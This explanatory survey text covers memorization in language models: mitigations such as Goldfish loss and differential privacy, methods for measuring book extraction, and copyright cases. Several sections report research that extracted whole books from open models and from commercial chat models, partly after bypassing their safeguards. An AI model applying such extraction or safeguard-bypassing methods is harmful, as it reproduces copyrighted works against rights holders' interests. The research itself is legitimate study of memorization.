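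Deduplication usually improves a model, so its main drawback is the computation it requires. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes deduplication as an engineering compromise at the scale of trillions of tokens. Removing whole documents can also discard the unique text around a repeated passage. Developers may also reintroduce repetition after deduplicating a corpus. K2-V2's developers valued deduplication largely because it let them choose which texts to repeat.

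### Leaving tokens out of the loss

Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, proposed a method that works even when copies remain. Their Goldfish loss skips some tokens when computing the training loss:

$$L_{\text{goldfish}}(x)=-\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i=1}^{n}G_i\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $G_i$ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, and $|G|$ is the number of tokens included in the loss. The model still uses the skipped tokens as context but is never trained to predict them. When it later generates the passage, it has to predict them without that training, and one wrong token usually makes the output diverge from the original.

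The program must skip the same tokens in every copy of a passage, or the model would eventually learn the whole passage. It therefore uses a hash function, which always turns the same preceding $h$ tokens into the same number between 0 and 1, and skips the next token if that number is below $1/k$.

Hans and colleagues illustrate the effect with a 256-token passage. A model that predicts each token with probability 0.999 reproduces the whole passage 77% of the time. If it never trained on a third of the tokens and predicts those with probability 0.95, the chance falls to about 1%.

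"Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!" reports an extreme test in which a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was trained for 100 epochs on 100 Wikipedia articles. With the ordinary loss, the model memorized 84 of them word for word. With a quarter of the tokens left out of the loss, it memorized none. The paper also describes 1.1-billion-parameter models pre-trained on 20 billion tokens that included 2,000 Wikipedia texts repeated 50 times. When a quarter or a third of the tokens were left out of the loss, the models reproduced these texts about as poorly as a model that had never trained on them.

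Membership inference still worked on these models. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the loss attack detected over 95% of the repeated texts after ordinary training, but under 10% when training skipped a quarter or a third of the tokens. The zlib attack still detected more than 60% at every setting. This is unsurprising because most tokens in each text still contribute to the loss.

The main drawback is that the model learns from fewer tokens. If a quarter of the tokens are skipped, a developer has to process 26.7 billion to count 20 billion in the loss. *Apertus* (2025), a Swiss family of open models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, uses a much milder setting in its runs of 15 trillion tokens. It skips 2% of the tokens and hashes the preceding 50.

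This setting comes from Xu and colleagues, who tested it on their repeated excerpts. After 128 exposures, the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model had Rouge-L scores above 0.95 on most excerpts, while the Goldfish models stayed below 0.4. Unrelated text scores about 0.18, so some memorization remained, and it tended to grow with model size and exposures. The largest Goldfish model predicted Wikipedia text slightly better than its ordinary counterpart, so there was no sign of lost quality.

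The milder setting, which skips 2% of tokens, protects short passages much less than long ones. A 50-token suffix contains one skipped token on average, and about 36% contain none. In the 256-token illustration, this setting lowers the chance of reproducing the whole passage from 77% to 60% if the model predicts each skipped token correctly with probability 0.95. If that probability is 0.5, the chance falls to 2%. The protection is therefore strongest for names, numbers and unusual words, which are harder to predict, provided that the hash selects them.

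An attacker may also extract more text by using beam search instead of greedy decoding. Hans and colleagues found that beam search had a larger advantage when training skipped fewer tokens. Xu and colleagues used only greedy decoding. Near-duplicates are another weakness, because changing one word changes the hash for the next $h$ tokens. With a 50-token hash, training can skip different tokens in differently edited copies over a long stretch, so the model may learn the whole passage from the copies together.

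### Moving text deeper into the window

The position effect suggests another safeguard, which is to keep protected text out of the early part of the window. Xu and colleagues tested this by replacing the first 4,000 tokens of each repeated excerpt with text from randomly chosen books. They then prompted the models with 500 tokens from the protected part that followed and compared the next 500 tokens the models generated with the true text.

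| 8B model, 128 exposures | Ordinary placement | Moved 4,000 tokens deeper |
|---|---|---|
| Rouge-L | 0.965 | 0.181 |
| Perplexity on the true continuation | 1.01 | 3.64 |

The model reproduced the protected text no better than unrelated text, as measured by Rouge-L, but it had still learned a great deal about the protected text. Its perplexity on the true continuation was 82.2 for excerpts with one exposure and 3.64 for those with 128, a difference of about 3.1 in average loss. A membership test based on loss would easily detect this difference. The prompts came only from the protected part, so the experiment does not show what happens if an attacker puts 4,000 tokens of other text in front.

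Xu and colleagues report no loss in general performance, and benchmark scores were similar, but perplexity on Wikipedia text was about 19% higher than with ordinary placement for both the 1-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter models. The method also requires knowing which texts to protect. If the filler is a separate document, the method may not work in training setups like that of Apertus, which prevent a model from using one document as context for another in the same window.

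### Differentially private pre-training

Differential privacy is the only one of these measures that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much the presence of one unit of training data can change the probability of any result of training. For two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in whether they contain one particular unit, and for any set $S$ of possible trained models,

$$P(\text{model from }D\in S)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(\text{model from }D'\in S)+\delta$$

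Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean stronger protection. VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model, has an $\varepsilon$ of at most 2 and a $\delta$ of at most $1.1\times10^{-10}$. The guarantee applies to individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, each of which may hold several short documents or part of a long one.

For membership inference, the guarantee means that no attack on a single sequence can have a true-positive rate much above $e^2$, or 7.4, times its false-positive rate. At a false-positive rate of 1%, an attack can catch at most about 7.4% of members, and flagging a sequence that had a 1% prior probability of being a member can raise that probability to at most about 7%. The guarantee is looser for average performance, because it allows an AUC of up to 0.88, well above what LiRA achieved on unprotected models trained for one epoch. But it holds for every sequence, however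 unusual, and for future attacks as well as known ones.

To get this guarantee, the training program shortens any sequence's gradient that exceeds a set length, which limits each sequence's effect on an update. It then adds random noise to the gradients, so it needs very large batches. VaultGemma's batches each contained about 518,000 sequences, or 530 million tokens, more than five times as many tokens as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's largest batch. The 100,000 updates used about 53 trillion tokens in total, or roughly four passes over the 13-trillion-token dataset.

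The model is still much weaker than Google's ordinary model of the same size. The table gives benchmark scores, with GPT-2 for comparison.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Private training may not explain the whole gap, since Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training recipe. The drop is largest on factual questions, as one would expect if the noise keeps the model from learning facts that appear in only a few sequences.

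Google's researchers also ran the standard extraction test on about a million training samples. They found no memorization in VaultGemma, even when they allowed edits to 10% of the suffix, but they found some in every ordinary Gemma model they tested.

Repetition weakens the guarantee because *VaultGemma* counts repeated sequences as separate units. If a text occurs in $m$ sequences, the limit for the text as a whole is based on $m\varepsilon$. The factor of 7.4 rises to 55 with two copies and to about 1.2 million with seven, the most copies of any document in the training mix. For the guarantee to cover a whole document, a developer has to remove its duplicates first or define the unit to include every copy.

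## Extraction of whole books and from deployed models

Extraction rates are usually averages over passages picked at random from a corpus. These averages don't show how much of one book can be extracted, which an author suing a developer needs to know, or what users of a chat product will see, which the company running it needs to know.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) show in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that an average extraction rate cannot be used to tell how much of any particular book a model has memorized. They drew three random samples from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 e-books, each with 40,000 passages of 100 tokens. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest extraction rate of the 13 models tested, at about 0.6%. That rate is consistent with the model having memorized 0.6% of every book, or all of about 1,200 books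 and nothing from the rest.

### How to compute coverage of a book

Cooper and colleagues moved a window through each book, ten characters at a time. At each step, they computed the probability that the model would generate a 50-token suffix when given the 50-token prefix before it, using top-40 sampling. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, which makes about 27,000 windows. The windows overlap heavily because a passage may be easy to extract from one starting point but not from another, and nobody outside the developer knows how the training program split the book.

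A suffix counts as extracted if its probability is at least some threshold $\tau$, usually 0.1%. Coverage is the share of the book that lies inside at least one such suffix:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau)=\frac{\text{characters inside at least one suffix with }p\ge\tau}{\text{characters in the book}}$$

Suppose a text has 1,000 characters, and three suffixes pass the threshold: characters 101 to 300, 111 to 310, and 601 to 800. The first two overlap and together cover 210 characters. The third adds 200, so coverage is 41%.

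Coverage is usually higher than the extraction rate for random passages from the same book, because each character falls in roughly 20 suffixes and counts as covered if any one of them is extracted. Coverage also depends on what else is in the file. The Books3 copy of *1984* includes a foreword and an appendix that Llama 3.1 70B has not memorized, so coverage is only 81% even though the model has memorized essentially the whole novel.

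The 0.1% threshold is strict. In a novel published in 2025, after the model was trained, the only suffixes that came close to it were the copyright notice and some popular quotations. The 68.5% reported earlier for *The Da Vinci Code* was measured with a far lower threshold, so it is not comparable with the figures below.

### Differences between books and models

Cooper and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 open-weight models. They picked 100 of the books at random and chose the other 100 themselves, including bestsellers, obscure academic titles and works by authors who were suing Meta. Ten of the models, from the Llama and Pythia families, had been trained on Books3. The training data for three others, from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google, was unknown. The last, Microsoft's Phi 4, had not been trained on whole copyrighted books and served as a control.

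The table gives coverage at the 0.1% threshold for six of the books.

| Book | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 1 65B | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek 67B | Qwen 2.5 72B | Phi 4 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 2.6% | 34.8% | 36.4% | 96.3% | 12.0% | 58.2% | 1.7% |
| *1984* | 16.2% | 67.3% | 71.2% | 81.2% | 12.5% | 30.6% | 5.1% |
| *Pride and Prejudice* | 56.9% | 72.6% | 74.0% | 84.2% | 33.4% | 27.3% | 5.6% |
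| *A Game of Thrones* | 0.8% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 39.4% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| *Beloved* | 0.5% | 1.9% | 3.6% | 12.5% | 0.3% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

*Sandman Slim*, by one of the authors suing Meta, is more typical than *Harry Potter*. Most of the 200 books had coverage below 2%, even on Llama 3.1 70B. Coverage of 0.4% is hardly evidence that a model memorized the novel, since Phi 4 reached 0.3% without training on it. The text that models reproduce from such books is often just the copyright notice.

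Larger models generally memorize more, but size is a poor guide to how much of a particular book a model has memorized. Llama 3.1 8B has higher coverage of *Pride and Prejudice* than the DeepSeek and Qwen models, which are more than eight times as large. Newer Llama models also tend to memorize more than older ones of similar size, even though Llama 3.1 trained on a much larger corpus than Llama 1. The bigger corpus did not reduce memorization of the popular books, perhaps because it contained more copies of them. The developer's choices matter too, since coverage of the same *Harry Potter* novel ranges from 12% to 96% among models of about 70 billion parameters.

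Low coverage does not prove that a model has memorized little of a book. Coverage of *Beloved* on Llama 3.1 70B rose from 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. Longer prompts had no such effect on the 2025 novel, so the extra matches reflect memorization. Some books in the training data stayed almost impossible to extract at every prompt length.

Much of *Harry Potter* takes only a few attempts to extract from Llama 3.1 70B. Coverage is 90.9% at a threshold of 1%, 75.4% at 10% and 43.3% at 50%.

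### A whole novel from its first words

The coverage measurement takes every prompt from the book, so an attacker using this method would already need at least half of the book. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried to recover *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Llama 3.1 70B starting with only the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" as a prompt. They used beam search to generate 50 tokens at a time and fed the model its own output as the next prompt.

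The result was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book. It scored 0.992 on a word-by-word similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in spacing, capital letters and italics. The model tended to end the text after each chapter, so the researchers inserted the next chapter heading to keep it going.

They present this as an extreme case, and most of the books they tested could not be recovered this way. Ma, Domingo and colleagues, in *Memorization*, also used a model from the Llama 3 70B family to reconstruct *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* with very high similarity from its first 500 tokens. They found that extraction rates rose with a book's popularity.

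### Four chat models in 2025

These experiments used models that only continue a text. Commercial chat models are also trained to follow instructions and refuse some requests, and providers may filter their output. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues showed that ChatGPT could still leak training data, although the longest verbatim string they recovered was only slightly over 4,000 characters.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They chose 13 books, mostly ones that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized. Eleven of the 13 were still in copyright in the United States. A fourteenth book, published after the models' training, served as a control. They gave the models a short passage from the start of each book and no other text from it.

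The researchers measured near-verbatim recall, the share of a book's words that the output reproduces in long, ordered blocks. A program finds runs of matching words, joins runs separated by very small gaps, and discards any block with fewer than 100 matching words. Words in the gaps do not count. A chance match is very unlikely because a 100-word block is more than twice as long as the usual 50-token suffix (about 38 words).

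The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the initial request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 complied only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. This took about 20 times as many attempts for GPT-4.1 as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and GPT-4.1 then refused to continue after the first chapter.

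Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced over 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. The last two are in the public domain, but *1984* is one of two in-copyright books that the study recovered almost whole, both from this model. Most other attempts recovered 10% of the book or less. Extraction failed at the first step on all four models for *The Duchess War*, one of the 13 books, and for the control.

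A low percentage can still be a lot of text. Grok 3 reproduced only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, but that was about 3,700 words. GPT-4.1 reproduced no long blocks of that book. It wrote a continuation with the same characters and events in different words. The measure doesn't count this kind of similarity, though a copyright court might consider it.

Ahmed and colleagues warn against using these results to rank the models, because they tuned the settings separately for each model and mostly report only the run that recovered the most from each book. Recall is also only a lower bound on memorization. They recovered more from GPT-4.1 when they put in more effort and used more of the books' text, so refusals had prevented some memorized passages from being extracted. However, the tested titles were ones that another model had memorized, so they are likely to give higher rates than ordinary books.

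Newer models have superseded all four. Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat interface by late November 2025, but the extraction procedure still worked on some of the tested systems in December. The percentages describe what 2025 products could reproduce, and current models need separate tests.

Refusals and filters do not remove what a model has memorized. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that further training on other books could make commercial models reproduce large parts of books they had previously withheld.

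### Adversarial rates and ordinary use

An adversarial test looks for the prompts most likely to produce memorized text. The rate in ordinary use also depends on how often people send such prompts. If $u(q)$ is the share of conversations that contain prompt $q$, and $p(q)$ is the probability that the product then outputs memorized text, the rate is

$$R=\sum_q u(q)\,p(q)$$

Suppose a prompt produces a page of a novel 90% of the time, but only one conversation in ten million contains that prompt. An adversarial test would measure a rate of 90%, which is how often a determined person could extract the page with that prompt. In ordinary use, the prompt would add only 0.000009 percentage points to the share of conversations that produce the page.

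How much of a memorized book a model reproduces depends heavily on the type of request. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o, without further training, to write passages based on plot summaries of 81 books. The longest stretch it reproduced verbatim was 26 words.

Even if a model rarely reproduces a passage verbatim, many users can receive the text when the product is widely used. Cooper and colleagues give an example: if a million users each send the opening of a passage that the model completes verbatim with a probability of 0.1%, about 1,000 of them would see the exact text.

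### The 0.00012% figure

A rate in ordinary use has become evidence in the lawsuits that the New York Times and other news organisations brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. Both sides asked the judge for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on September 4, 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining regurgitation*, an article on the trade news site PPC Land, reports the figures from the case. OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversation logs and found 24 instances of verbatim reproduction:

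$$\frac{24}{20{,}000{,}000}=0.0000012=0.00012\%$$

If the logs are a random sample of independent conversations, sampling error alone gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.00008% to 0.00018%. The longest passages were 29 and 43 words, about the length of a 50-token suffix.

The publishers' experts reported similarly low rates, from 0.00011% for the Times down to 0.000002% for The Intercept. The Intercept's rate would be less than half a conversation in 20 million, so its expert must have divided by something other than the number of conversations, such as the number of individual responses. The rates may therefore not be directly comparable.

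The publishers' experts also ran adversarial tests with more than 250 million prompts, some on non-public models. According to Rijo, these produced partial copies of fewer than 2.6% of the works in the case and extracted an average of under 4.4% of each work. In another test, prompts covering 710 of the works produced more than 68,000 outputs and no verbatim reproduction. If those outputs were independent, this rules out a rate above about 0.004% for prompts of that kind. The test is too small to confirm a rate as low as 0.00012%, which would produce an average of only 0.08 instances in 68,000 outputs.

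The two sides' counts from ordinary use are close, so the more important disagreement is about what the count can prove. Most ChatGPT conversations have nothing to do with these publishers' articles, and including them lowers the rate. If one conversation in 1,000 concerned such an article, and all 24 instances came from those conversations, the rate among them would be 0.12%, which is 1,000 times the overall rate. A count of verbatim matches also misses close paraphrases. The logs are weak evidence of how much text the weights contain, because they come from a finished product with safeguards in place.

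Some matches in such logs may not involve memorization because, as Rijo points out, a chat product can fetch a web page during the conversation and copy from it. Before counting a match as extraction, investigators need to know whether the product had fetched the article. The publishers also argue that acquiring the articles and training on them were separate acts of copying, and the rate of verbatim output has no direct bearing on those claims.

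### When the model itself may be a copy

Copyright law treats the text a model outputs separately from the model. The two US rulings of 2025 on training with books found that such training can be fair use, and noted that the plaintiffs had no compelling evidence of models outputting copies of their works. Another question is whether the weights contain a copy of a work, even if no user ever sees it.

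*Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports that German and English courts have reached different answers on whether a model is or contains a copy of works it was trained on. A Munich court found in November 2025 that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics that it could output. An English court held that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it. US courts have rejected the claim that a model is automatically a derivative work of everything it trained on, but have not decided whether memorized text in the weights is a copy.

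Lemley and Cooper think that courts applying current US law will most likely take a functional approach, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They find this outcome unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these cases, as disclosed in the article.

Under such a test, the outcome of a case could depend on the number of attempts and the kind of prompt. Llama 3.1 70B would probably count as containing a copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, since a few words and a short program are enough to recover the book. It would be hard to say the same of *Sandman Slim*. Other books fall between these two, with many passages that each take hundreds of attempts to extract, and courts would have to decide how much effort still counts as straightforward. The answer might also differ between a chat product that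 refuses the request and downloadable weights with no filter.

Cooper and colleagues note that if the weights do count as a copy, every download might be a separate distribution of the book. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 per infringed work, and courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, though fair use might still protect the developer. For text that appears in outputs, they think the case against the developer is stronger when simple prompts produce it than when a user has to run hundreds or thousands of prompts.

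The variation between books also makes it difficult for authors to sue as a group. Members of a US class action must share common questions of fact, but whether a model memorized a book has to be tested one book at a time, and the results can differ even between books by the same author.

*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) argues for judging copyright risk from a model's outputs, using established copyright standards. How often a model reproduces training text in ordinary use would then matter more, and the contents of its weights would matter less.
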